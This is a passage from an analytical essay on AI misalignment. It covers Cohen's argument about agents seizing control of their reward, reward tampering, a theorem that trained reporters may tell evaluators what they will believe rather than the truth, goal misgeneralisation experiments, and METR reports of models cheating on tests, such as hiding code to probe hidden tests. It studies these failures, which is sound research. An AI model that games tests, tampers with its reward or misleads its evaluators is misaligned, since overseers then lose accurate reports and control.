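Cohen defends the argument's six assumptions in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In plain terms, they are:

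1. A sufficiently advanced agent is at least as good as a person at thinking up hypotheses about its surroundings.
2. It probably weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally.
3. It probably doesn't start with a strong bias against the proximal hypothesis.
4. It can test the two hypotheses against each other cheaply.
5. If we can't conceive of a theoretical argument that rules an achievement out, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
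6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at a game, if winning is possible.

The first four assumptions are enough to conclude that the agent would try the card. The last two concern what it would do to keep getting the reward. People could take the card away, so the agent has a reason to stop them. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and his colleagues conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving none for growing food. Outcompeting people takes a far more capable agent than trying the card does, and Cohen doesn't expect merely human-level AI to pose this danger directly. The argument about what rewards can teach the agent doesn't depend on whether it would take over the world.

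The third assumption would probably fail in a case Cohen describes, where an agent has only ever seen chessboards. "The world is a chessboard, and reward comes from winning" is a much shorter hypothesis than "the world is the Earth, which contains a computer that simulates chess, and reward comes from a memory cell that records who won". An agent that prefers simple hypotheses might never seriously consider the longer one. But an agent that does useful work in the real world has to know about computers and cameras anyway, so the proximal hypothesis adds little complexity. Cohen also expects developers to build many agents on ready-made models of the world. The argument seems right for systems trained on text about reinforcement learning, which hardly need to invent the proximal hypothesis for themselves.

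A moderate bias doesn't help much if the agent plans far ahead. At odds of 999 to 1, the card's expected gain is 0.0007 a step. Over 100,000 steps this comes to 70, so the agent should be willing to give up a lot of reward to try the card once. An agent that cared only about its next reward wouldn't try it if it had to give up even 0.001 of reward to do so. Cohen therefore thinks that shortsighted agents and agents that stop learning could violate the fourth assumption, in which case the argument wouldn't apply to them. He doubts that many developers would settle for either kind of agent without a special reason.

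Cohen is less confident about the second assumption. Developers often train a system to stay close to what a person would do, and it might then not try the card even if trying it would be worthwhile. Using deliberately optimistic estimates, he gives a 40% chance that at least 40% of the very advanced agents built by developers who ignore his argument would violate this assumption anyway.

More elaborate feedback doesn't solve the problem. For example, designers could reward an agent for courses of action it hasn't taken, by asking a person how good the world would be after each one. But the person would have to judge from a record of the agent's actions and observations. If a sequence of actions secretly launched a harmful program while the observations looked normal, the person would probably rate it too highly. The agent would then learn that a state of the world is as good as someone reading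 the record would think it is.

### Scoring the world instead of the signal

Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes designers who reward an agent for putting an apricot on a plate. A more capable agent could fake the input instead. It seems natural to give the agent a goal about the apricot rather than one about its own inputs.

Petersen discusses a design of this kind by Bill Hibbard, called a utility agent. One part estimates the state of the world, and another part, the utility function, scores that state. A utility agent that wants paperclips has no reason to tape a photograph in front of its camera. It would know that the photograph hadn't changed the number of paperclips, so the score would stay the same. The philosopher Robert Nozick described a similar choice when he asked whether we would enter a machine that gave us wonderful experiences while we achieved nothing outside it.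 An ordinary reward-seeking agent would enter, but in general a utility agent would not.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, examine which designs remove an agent's incentive to interfere with its rewards. They diagram the causal links between the agent's actions and its reward. The agent can have an instrumental goal of influencing something only if that thing lies on a path from one of its actions to the reward, so a diagram can rule the incentive out. The presence of a path doesn't prove that the incentive exists.

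An agent can tamper with its reward in two ways. It can change the reward function, which is the program that computes the number, or it can change the information that the program receives. A bug in one version of *Super Mario* lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves, so a capable agent could in principle use it to set its own score. The taped photograph changes only the program's input.

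To prevent tampering with the program, designers can build an agent that judges every possible future by its current reward function. In Everitt and colleagues' running example, an agent on a grid earns a point for each diamond in a goal area and loses a point for each rock. Suppose the grid has one diamond and three rocks, and the agent could rewrite the function so that rocks also earn a point. An agent that simply wants high numbers would rewrite it, push everything into the goal area and collect 4 points. An agent that judges this future by its current function scores it 1 − 3 = −2, so it leaves the function alone and moves only the diamond into the goal area, for 1 point.

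This doesn't stop the paperclip machine from using the tape, because its present program already gives a high score to a photograph of paperclips. Preventing that requires an agent that scores the state of the world, as Hibbard proposed. Cohen objects that Everitt and colleagues' solution works only if the agent already has a correct model of its environment. Nobody can write a perfect model of the real world by hand, and an agent that has to learn one must again guess what its inputs mean. He also thinks that tampering with the program is a problem only for some designs. If an agent's reward function is fixed and its model of the world leaves that function out, the agent would never consider changing it.

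Petersen replies to Hibbard that such an agent has to ignore most differences between states of the world and attend to the relevant ones, which seem to depend on its goals. The particles in a chair, for example, could be arranged in countless ways that would look and feel exactly the same to us, and not even a superintelligence could keep track of them all. If the agent also has to learn which differences are relevant, it may learn descriptions of the world that make its goals easier to achieve, or descriptions that only make them look achieved. Petersen compares the second outcome to wishful thinking.

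If the paperclip machine learned its category of "paperclip" from camera images, the category might include very good photographs of paperclips. The machine would then give a high score to a world containing such a photograph, even though it correctly estimated the position of every piece of paper in the factory.

Hibbard's design still helps, because a utility agent with a roughly correct category of paperclips has no general reason to fool itself, whereas an agent that wants high inputs always does. False information would usually make the utility agent worse at producing paperclips. But designers who score the world still have to make the score about paperclips, and they can't do this with rewards alone.

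An agent that learns its goal from feedback can take another shortcut to reward by changing its own reward function and avoiding correction. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that does this instead of finding out whether its user wants rocks or diamonds. Petersen uses "thinkful wishing" for a system's underlying tendency to change what it wants to match what it can easily get. People do this when they decide that grapes they can't reach are probably sour.

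### Perfect feedback and honest answers

Cohen's agent keeps receiving rewards, so it can experiment. Designers also need to know what a system will do after training, when there may be no rewards. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study this for systems that answer questions in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They want such a system to be honest, meaning that it gives whichever answer it considers most likely to be true. An honest answer can still be false, as when a football referee trusts a linesman's mistaken call.

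The main example is an AI weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. If the developers ask about the temperature, they can check the answer against the measurements and give a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. But the measurements don't include sunshine. The reporter may be able to infer sunshine from them, perhaps better than the developers can. When the developers ask about sunshine, they can only reward the answer that they themselves believe.

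If the developers' beliefs are always correct during training, a reporter that says what is most probably true and one that says what the developers will believe earn the same reward, because they give the same answers. Suppose the wind gauge later jams at "no wind", and the reporter learns of the fault but the developers don't. An honest reporter would estimate the wind from the other measurements. The other kind, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator, would say that there is no wind, because that is what the developers will believe.

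They treat this as a case of goal misgeneralisation, which they define by two conditions:

- In every training condition, the system does as well as possible by the training objective.
- In new conditions, it does as well as possible by some other objective, and very badly by the training objective.

A reporter that answered at random once the gauge jammed would not meet this definition, because it would not succeed at any objective, even the wrong one.

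A training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if the same policies are best for both in every training condition. Friedl and colleagues prove a lemma about any such environment. It assumes that the other objective differs enough for pursuing it to go very badly by the training objective in some new condition. It also assumes that the training method is indifferent between systems that perform optimally in training, so that for all the developers know, it could produce any of them. The proof is short:

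1. Consider a system that pursues the other objective as well as possible everywhere.
2. Because the environment is ambiguous, this system is also optimal by the training objective throughout training.
3. The training method may therefore produce it.
4. In the new condition, it does very badly by the training objective, so it misgeneralises.

The impossibility theorem applies this lemma to honesty. If the people or programs that evaluate answers make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, an indifferent training method may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. So even with perfect feedback, no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system. Perfect feedback makes the two objectives impossible to tell apart, just as the accurate box left the agent's odds at 9 to 1.

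The theorem shows that perfect feedback doesn't guarantee an honest system, but like Petersen's argument, it gives no probability. Someone who thinks that perfect feedback usually produces honest systems can therefore accept every step of the proof.

Such a person could also question whether training is neutral between systems that perform equally well. Training algorithms may favour some of them, for example because they are simpler. An honest reporter might be simpler because it has to model only the weather, while an evaluation simulator also has to model how the developers will interpret it. But if the developers rely on a crude rule, such as "no rain means sunshine", predicting their answer could be easier than learning meteorology. Cohen's third assumption raises much the same question, and neither argument settles it for the systems people actually build.

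A stronger result holds when the mistakes in the feedback are predictable. Suppose that cold, dry, windless days are usually foggy, but that the developers judge nine out of ten of them to be sunny. The reporter can recognise these days from its measurements, and on them it earns an average reward of 0.9 for saying "sunny" and 0.1 for giving the honest answer. Friedl and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that if the evaluator's mistakes in training are learnable in this way, every system that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes needn't have this effect, because if the developers misjudged one day in ten with no pattern, the honest answer would still earn the most reward.

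The theorem assumes that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables, so that "sunshine" means the same to both. Without this assumption, even the definition of an honest answer becomes unclear, for much the same reasons that Cappelen and Dever worry about alien contents. The theorem also doesn't cover feedback based on what happens inside a system, which Friedl and colleagues suggest for further work.

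### Whether systems come to want reward

Cohen's agent forms hypotheses about where its rewards come from and tries to get more reward. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that training by reward needn't produce such an agent. Reward can make a machine more likely to bend wire even if the machine has no representation of reward. If the machine never tried the tape in training, the training never strengthened a tendency to use it.

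Cohen accepts that a chess program could earn reward at a superhuman level while trying only to win at chess. But he thinks that in other tasks a system has to aim at reward to do well. For example, a system that constantly finds itself in unfamiliar video games and plays each one 50 times would have to use its early attempts to find out what the game rewards, and then pursue that.

People who share Turner's view replied to Cohen that humans manage this by starting with a general idea of success in games and adapting it to each game. Cohen answered that if reward measures success, then looking for what causes success and doing it is the same as looking for what causes reward and doing it. He added that a system that had found this strategy useful in games would consider it elsewhere and discover that it works there too.

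The video game examples show that a capable system may have to investigate what produces its reward. It is less clear that the system must value reward for its own sake. Someone playing an unfamiliar game may work hard for points and lose all interest in them when the game ends. Likewise, a system could pursue reward only in tasks where it believes reward is the goal. That would still be a problem if it believed this about every task.

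Both sides also cite humans as evidence. Most people don't spend their lives trying to maximise the dopamine in their brains, which suggests that learning from reward doesn't make a creature want reward. Cohen replies that this would be good evidence only if people got all their goals through reinforcement learning, and they don't. For example, people feel attracted to others before any romantic experience could have rewarded the attraction. His opponents doubt that genes can specify such goals, because it seems hard for a genome to locate a concept such as death in a developing brain. Cohen agrees that it seems hard but thinks innate desires show that genes do it somehow.

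His side of this exchange is more convincing, but his reply also limits what his argument implies about language models. They learn from human writing before they receive any rewards, so they aren't pure reinforcement learners either. They may already have something like goals when reward training begins, and the training might strengthen those goals instead of creating a desire for reward.

The 2026 result on learnable mistakes helps identify when training favours reward-seeking. If doing the intended task always earns the most reward in training, a system that wants reward has no advantage over one that wants to do the task. If training predictably rewards something else in some cases, the system that wants to do the task loses reward in each of them. However, Friedl and colleagues define an evaluation simulator by the answers it gives, not by its motives. A weather reporter with a fixed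 habit of calling cold, windless days sunny would earn as much reward on those days as one that wanted the developers' approval. The two would answer differently only if the developers changed how they judged reports about fog.

Evidence from real systems is still thin. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue reward hacking. Their work shows that a model can acquire this kind of objective when researchers try to instil it, but not how often ordinary training has the same effect. Claude Opus 4.8 provides more relevant evidence, because it showed signs of reasoning about a grader nobody had mentioned while Anthropic was training it for general use. These signs suggest that a model can think of a grader unprompted, as Cohen's first assumption requires, but not that it wants approval.

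An experimenter could try to find out whether a system wants reward by convincing it that nobody will reward or grade what it does next. If the reward program seemed to be off for good, a machine that wanted paperclips would keep bending wire, while one that wanted reward would have no reason to continue unless it thought it could switch the program back on. But a machine that carried on might also be acting from habit, or might not have believed the experimenter.

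## Trained systems that learned a different goal from the one intended

Premise 3 of the argument is that candidate goals lead to different behaviour when a system becomes more capable or its circumstances change. Researchers have tested this by training small systems with a correct reward, changing their surroundings and watching what they then pursue. In goal misgeneralisation, a system competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. This differs from reward hacking because the system now scores poorly on the reward as well as failing at the intended goal.

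### Coins, cheese and keys

The first demonstrations used simple video games. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns a reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested it on levels where the coin could be anywhere. The agent still dodged monsters well, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

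An agent that ignores coins will still bump into many of them. *CoinRun* (2023) repeats the experiment and reports that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference could come from the agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made the coin invisible and found that their agent earned almost the same reward as before, so it had probably been hitting coins by accident.

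When Langosco and colleagues separated the two goals by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin in the test. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of their training levels, and their agent then collected the coin wherever it was.

Langosco and colleagues got a similar result with a mouse in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they later moved it, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. Going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese in training, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

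In a third game, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the icons in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it was carrying. The agent pursued keys as if they were valuable in themselves, rather than only as a means of opening chests.

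In one experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designers wanted the agent to find lines or yellow things, and the training did not distinguish between those two goals.

### Agents that change their own circumstances

An agent's own actions can bring about the change that reveals it learned a different goal from the one intended. In a game that Shah and colleagues designed, the agent earns a point for each apple it collects and loses one whenever a monster catches it. Shields earn nothing, but a shielded agent destroys a monster that runs into it. The agent trained on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present and collecting shields was sensible. In games of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters,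 then kept collecting shields it no longer needed and got fewer apples than an agent trained on the longer games.

The short games contained some evidence against this goal, since the agent ate some apples and never got any reward for a shield. But an agent that overvalued shields could still do well in them. Training on games of 100 steps fixed the problem, because these included stretches without monsters.

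In another of their games, an agent earns a point for each tree it chops down, and trees grow back faster when more are standing. At first the agent chopped so few trees that getting better at chopping always earned it more points, so "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" were both consistent with its experience. Once it became skilled, it usually felled every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. When the experimenters set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees never came back once all were gone, so the agent couldn't recover by learning from its mistake.

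Shah and colleagues designed both games to produce the failure, but they also found it in a case that nobody had designed for that purpose. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and had learned to follow a partner that visited them correctly. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that used a wrong order, the agent followed it and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. The agent could observe its penalties, so in principle it had enough information to stop following.

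### How many separating cases training needs

If a few well-chosen levels can fix the coin agent, designers need to know how many are enough and how to find them. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues study both questions in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). They call a level distinguishing if an agent can pursue the unintended goal as well as possible and still do badly at the intended one. A maze with the cheese in the corner is not distinguishing, but one with the cheese elsewhere usually is.

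Ordinary training optimizes average reward over a fixed mix of levels, and in practice it stops slightly short of the maximum. Suppose one maze in a hundred has its cheese away from the corner, and an agent scores 1 for finding the cheese and 0 for missing it. An agent that always goes to the corner averages 0.99. If training stops 0.01 short of the maximum, it may produce this agent, which scores 0 in a world where the cheese is never in the corner.

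Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the share of levels that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates, some agent that passes training will pursue the unintended goal. This theorem covers training conditions that separate the goals too rarely, as well as those that never separate them, which the 2026 lemma about misgeneralisation already covered.

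The alternative they study depends on regret, which measures how much better an agent could have done on a level:

regret = best achievable score − the agent's score

Part of the training process, called the adversary, looks for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. The method is called minimax regret because it aims to minimize the agent's maximum regret.

| Agent | Average score in training | Worst regret on any level |
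| --- | --- | --- |
| Goes to the cheese | 1 | 0 |
| Goes to the corner | 0.99 | 1 |

The two agents have almost the same average score, but their regret differs as much as possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent's worst regret is within some margin of the lowest possible, its score on any mix of the available levels will be within the same margin of the best score. In the basic version of the theorem, the agent can see the whole level.

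They tested this in three small grid games, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 10% down to 0.001%. Two were versions of the cheese maze and the keys and chests. In the third, the cheese usually lay on a dish, which the mouse might pursue instead. Ordinary training produced systems with the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of levels in the first two games and 1% in the third. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not enough in every game.

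When 1% of mazes distinguished reaching the cheese from reaching the corner, every regret-based method tested trained the mouse to go to the cheese. The best version worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. It could edit levels as well as reuse them, and it computed the best achievable score exactly. That score can't be computed exactly for most real tasks, so the more practical versions use the highest score the agent has ever achieved on a level. This worked badly in the keys and chests game, because an agent rarely does well by chance on levels with few chests. The adversary's regret estimates were therefore too low, and the version that edited levels did worse than ordinary training.

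The method is attractive because designers don't have to guess the unintended goal in advance. But it needs levels that distinguish the intended goal from the unintended one, and a correct reward on those levels. The paperclip machine fails the second requirement because its rule gives a high score to a photograph of paperclips. An adversary that put tape in the factory would therefore find no regret when the machine used it.

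### What predicts the acquired goal

Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent tends to learn an unintended goal if that goal's features are easier to recognise or if it offers more frequent success, as when keys were more plentiful than opened chests. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, test such ideas more systematically. They trained agents to find a coloured shape in a maze, using three colours and four shapes. Twelve agents learned one goal and 96 learned two in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, running 100 trials for each of 276 pairs. Some objects had a colour or shape that had never been part of a goal.

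The agents made fairly consistent choices between unfamiliar objects, although nothing in their training required those choices to be sensible. Brown and Young fitted a score to each object, much as Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to language models' choices. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's choices correctly predicted which object it preferred in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

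Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest influence on the agents' choices and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. An agent trained to find a red cross strongly preferred crosses, but one trained to find a red diamond mostly chose red objects. The same kind of ambiguous training therefore led to different goals, depending on which feature the network learned more readily.

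Earlier training also affected the agents' preferences. An agent trained first to find a blue diamond and then a red cross still had a preference for blue things and diamonds. An agent trained first to find a red diamond and then a red cross developed an even stronger preference for red, but its preference for crosses was much weaker than that of an agent trained on the red cross alone.

Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's score is the sum of its features' scores. Training on an object raises its score to a fixed target, with a larger share of the increase going to features that the network learns easily. With invented numbers, suppose the target is 6, red and diamond are equally easy to learn, and cross gets twice red's share.

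| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red cross only | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 4 | 2 | 4 |

In the second row, the red diamond first reaches 6 points, 3 for each feature. A red cross then already has 3 points for being red, so it needs only 3 more, of which red gets 1 and cross gets 2. The agent has little reason to learn about crosses because red already supplies half the points it needs. The diamond shape keeps its 3 points because nothing in the second stage lowers them. By these numbers, the agent would still prefer a red diamond (7) to the red cross it trained on most recently (6).

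The full model also lets training on one feature change the score of another. Brown and Young fitted it to 298 agents, including some that trained with a distracting second object in the maze. Given only an agent's training history, it correctly predicted the favourite in 87.71% of the clear cases. A version that left out everything before the last stage was right in 77.28%, so the most recent goal is a poor guide on its own. A version that left out the order of the stages was right in 87.10%. Order had a real effect when the two goals shared a feature, but it explained little of the overall variation.

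These results are encouraging for anyone who hopes to predict a system's goal from its training. But every agent had the same kind of network, Brown and Young trained each one only once, and the agents' goals were simple combinations of colour and shape. A different network might learn colours more easily than shapes.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Language models can pick up the wrong pattern even without a reward. Shah and colleagues gave the model Gopher ten examples of a dialogue in which a computer evaluates expressions such as "x + y − 3" after asking the user for the unknown values. Every example had two unknowns. The model handled expressions with one or three unknowns well, but when asked for 6 + 2 it replied, "What's 6?" It seems to have learned to ask at least one question before answering, although the prompt told it to give the value once all the variables were known.

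Later experiments changed models more permanently by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, usually on much less data. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of an assistant supplying code with security vulnerabilities. The models then wrote insecure code and also gave toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

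The examples can be described as showing an assistant that writes insecure code, one that lets the user down, or one that behaves like someone who wishes the user harm. Two controls help to choose between these descriptions. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have the broad effect, so fine-tuning on code isn't enough to cause it. Fine-tuning on insecure code that the examples presented as educational didn't have the effect either. In that control the assistant still writes insecure code, but it has an innocent reason to. The apparent intention behind the code, as well as the code itself, therefore seems to affect what the models learned from the original data.

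In another experiment from 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for birds. The model behaved as though it were living in the nineteenth century, even in conversations unrelated to birds. The rule "use old names for birds" fit the training data, but the model learned something closer to "answer as someone would have at the time".

Both results show that a model can learn a much broader pattern from its training data than its trainers intended, but they don't show that it acquired a goal. A model that answers like a Victorian need not have any goal related to the nineteenth century, and a model that gives malicious answers may be playing a character. To find out whether it has a malicious goal, we would have to test whether it persistently pursues harm when it can take actions, and whether it tries another way when the first fails.

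One explanation is that fine-tuning can select a way of behaving that the model already had. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built models in which this clearly happens. They taught a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions as either of two characters. Alice answers questions labelled "A" correctly and refuses those labelled "B", while Bob does the reverse. After this first stage, the model played each character about half the time.

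They then rewarded the model for correct answers to questions labelled "A". The reward didn't depend on the character, but only Alice answered these questions, so the model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on questions labelled "A" and fell from 0.40 to 0 on the same questions labelled "B". Rewarding correct answers under the other label had the opposite effect. The model hadn't forgotten anything, because either character could answer the questions. The same pattern appeared in other models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

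In another version, the questions were labelled with years. Training on questions marked 2025 improved the model's answers for that year but not for 2026 or 2027, and more training on 2026 didn't help with 2027. A designer who kept retraining such a model on the latest data would always be a year behind. A network can evidently learn behaviour of the form "paperclips during testing and images afterwards", contrived as that goal looks, if something causes it to. Barzdukas and colleagues produced such behaviour deliberately and say that their construction may not resemble natural failures.

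### Goals or habits?

A sceptic might say that the coin agent has no goal, only a habit of moving right. In an experiment that bears on this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it kept going right and passed through. An agent whose goal was to reach the wall should have stopped there or come back.

The same network has a critic, the value function that estimates future reward during training. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. The critic had learned to predict reward at the wall, but the part of the network that chooses actions had learned to go right, so an inspector who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

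So "reach the end of the level" is probably not the agent's goal. "Move right" fits better, but it could describe either a goal or a habit. We could test this with levels in which the agent has to go left before it can get further right. Turning back and finding the way round would be evidence of a goal, while continuing to push against the obstacle would suggest a habit. We could also reverse the level so that the exit was on the left.

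The maze agent already does something like the first test. Each maze is new to it, and walls often block the direct route to the corner, so a habit of going up and right would often leave it stuck. An agent that reaches the same place by many different routes has a goal in the functional sense, even if that goal is only to get to the corner.

Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test of whether an agent's path is more probable if the agent is pursuing some goal or if it is following fixed responses to what it sees. They tried the test on paths they had constructed in a simple grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent that always walked to the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, and only 0.0674 for one that mostly wandered at random. The test can therefore separate clear cases, but the computation quickly becomes impractical for complex environments, and the result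 depends on which goals and responses the tester considers.

Shah and colleagues avoid the question by defining goal misgeneralisation without reference to anything inside the system. On their definition, a system misgeneralises if three things hold in the new situation:

- It could do the intended task, at least after a little extra tuning.
- It doesn't do the intended task.
- Its behaviour amounts to doing some other task well.

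The coin agent can meet this definition whether it has a goal or only a habit. It therefore shows that a correct reward does not guarantee the intended behaviour, but it is not enough to support premise 3, which is about goals. The difference matters because a goal and a habit lead to different predictions about a more capable system, as they did for the two paperclip machines with identical training records.

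*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a better model of the world normally helps a planning system in unfamiliar situations. But if the part that scores outcomes is wrong, training that improves the system's planning can make the result worse, because it pursues the wrong goal more effectively.

Internal evidence could also help to distinguish a goal from a habit. If changing one internal feature made the mouse head for a different place by whatever route was open, the feature would be working as we would expect a goal to work. If the change only affected how often the mouse turned right, the feature would more likely be part of a habit.

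### Small agents and large models

The agents in these experiments are much simpler than language models. The coin agent had never seen a coin outside the game, and nobody could tell it that getting the coin was the goal. A language model has read a great deal about what people want, and designers can give it instructions. This should rule out many, though not necessarily all, of the odd goals that a small agent might learn.

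But a system can have information about the intended goal without using it. The agent that followed a misleading partner could see its own penalties, and Gopher asked what 6 is despite an instruction that ruled out this pointless question. Models have improved greatly since Gopher, and a current one would be unlikely to ask that. The fine-tuning results are harder to dismiss, because models as capable as GPT-4o had presumably learned to be helpful before fine-tuning on insecure code changed them.

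With large models, it can also be hard to establish that the reward was correct. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Perhaps it had learned to be informative because its training contained few harmful requests. But its raters were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such advice. If they did, the reward was at fault and the case isn't goal misgeneralisation.

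The small experiments show that two goals can lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour afterwards, and that a system may then pursue the wrong goal skilfully. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens, since researchers built most of them to produce the failure. Shah and colleagues suggest estimating the frequency by listing many features that never vary in training, such as the position of the coin, then varying them one at a time and counting how many changes cause a system to pursue the wrong goal. For a large model, the list would be very long, and the hardest features to include would be those that nobody had noticed were constant.

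## Rewards and instructions satisfied in unintended ways

The coin agent had a correct reward and scored badly on it. A system can also score well on its reward, or do exactly what an instruction says, and still fail to do what its designers wanted. This can happen because the designers chose a reward that encourages something they don't want, or because the reward was adequate but the system learned a different goal from it.

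### Two faults that look the same

Suppose a company trains a system to write software and rewards it whenever its program passes a set of tests. A customer later asks the system for a program that sorts lists of numbers, and supplies a test in which the program should return 1, 2, 3 when given 3, 1, 2. The system delivers a program that passes the test but is useless, because it returns 1, 2, 3 whatever list it receives.

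The reward may have been wrong. If the company trained the system on a few fixed tests that it could see, a program that printed the expected answers earned the full reward, and training strengthened the behaviour that the customer got. Or the company may have written new, hidden tests for each program, so that only working programs passed. In that case the reward was right every time, but the system still learned to aim at passing tests rather than at writing programs that work, because the two always went together in training. That would be goal misgeneralisation, and it became visible only because the customer left a test where the system could see it.

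The useless program looks the same either way. The company could find out more by searching its training records for rewarded programs that printed their answers. If it finds any, it has to correct the reward, because more training with the old one would make things worse. If it finds none, it has to add tasks in which the system can see a test but earns nothing for copying out the answer.

Sometimes even complete records fit both diagnoses. If nobody held up a photograph while the paperclip machine was in training, every reward it received was correct, even though the rule that produced those rewards was faulty. The fault starts to matter only if the machine is still learning when it finds the tape.

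The philosopher Travis LaCroix (2026) separates the faults differently in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treating a badly specified objective as one source of misalignment and unequal information as another. In his view, a system with a perfectly specified objective can still fail because nobody can check what it produces. He identifies an AI system's values with the objective function that people program into it. By that definition, the system trained with hidden tests had the right values all along, and the problem was that the company didn't know how it would behave. The company's ignorance was part of the problem, but so was what the system learned to aim at, which LaCroix's definition has no word for.

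### A boat that circled for points

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to drive a boat in a racing game called CoastRunners. The designers wanted it to finish the race quickly. Instead it went round in circles, kept hitting the same green blocks, and got a high score without finishing. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) presents the case as a mistake in the reward.

DeepMind (2020), another AI laboratory, attributes the mistake to the reward the agent got for hitting the green blocks along the track. Designers often add such shaping rewards because an agent learns faster if it is rewarded on the way to finishing a task. But shaping rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are potential-based, meaning that each step subtracts what the previous step added.

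Suppose, with invented numbers, that finishing earns 100 points and ends the race, while a small circuit past three blocks earns 30 points and the boat can repeat it. After four circuits the boat has 120 points and can keep going. If the designers had used a potential-based reward, the boat would have gained points by approaching a block and lost them by moving away. Ignoring discounting, a full circuit would then have earned nothing, and finishing would have remained the best plan.

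The first diagnosis clearly fits the boat, since circling earned the agent more reward than anything else it could do. We still don't know what the agent had learned to pursue. It could have been steering towards points or green blocks, or just have had a habit of turning. Moving the blocks to another part of the course would at least have distinguished the habit from the other two.

### Models that cheat on tests

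Far more capable systems now find ways to pass tests without doing the work. METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do on their own, used an AI monitor to read the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 and detected many cases of cheating. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) attributes the reward hacking in its evaluations to misalignment, on the grounds that the models know users don't want them to cheat and do so anyway.

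A system can pass a test and fail the user without cheating. METR gave an AI agent a small set of real software tasks, and the agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed manual review. The agent may have been making an honest attempt at work that the tests measured badly. A high score and a poor result therefore do not by themselves establish reward hacking, and an investigator also has to look at how the system got the score.

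In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallows. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

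The estimate of the model's ability depends enormously on how METR scores these attempts:

| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | – |

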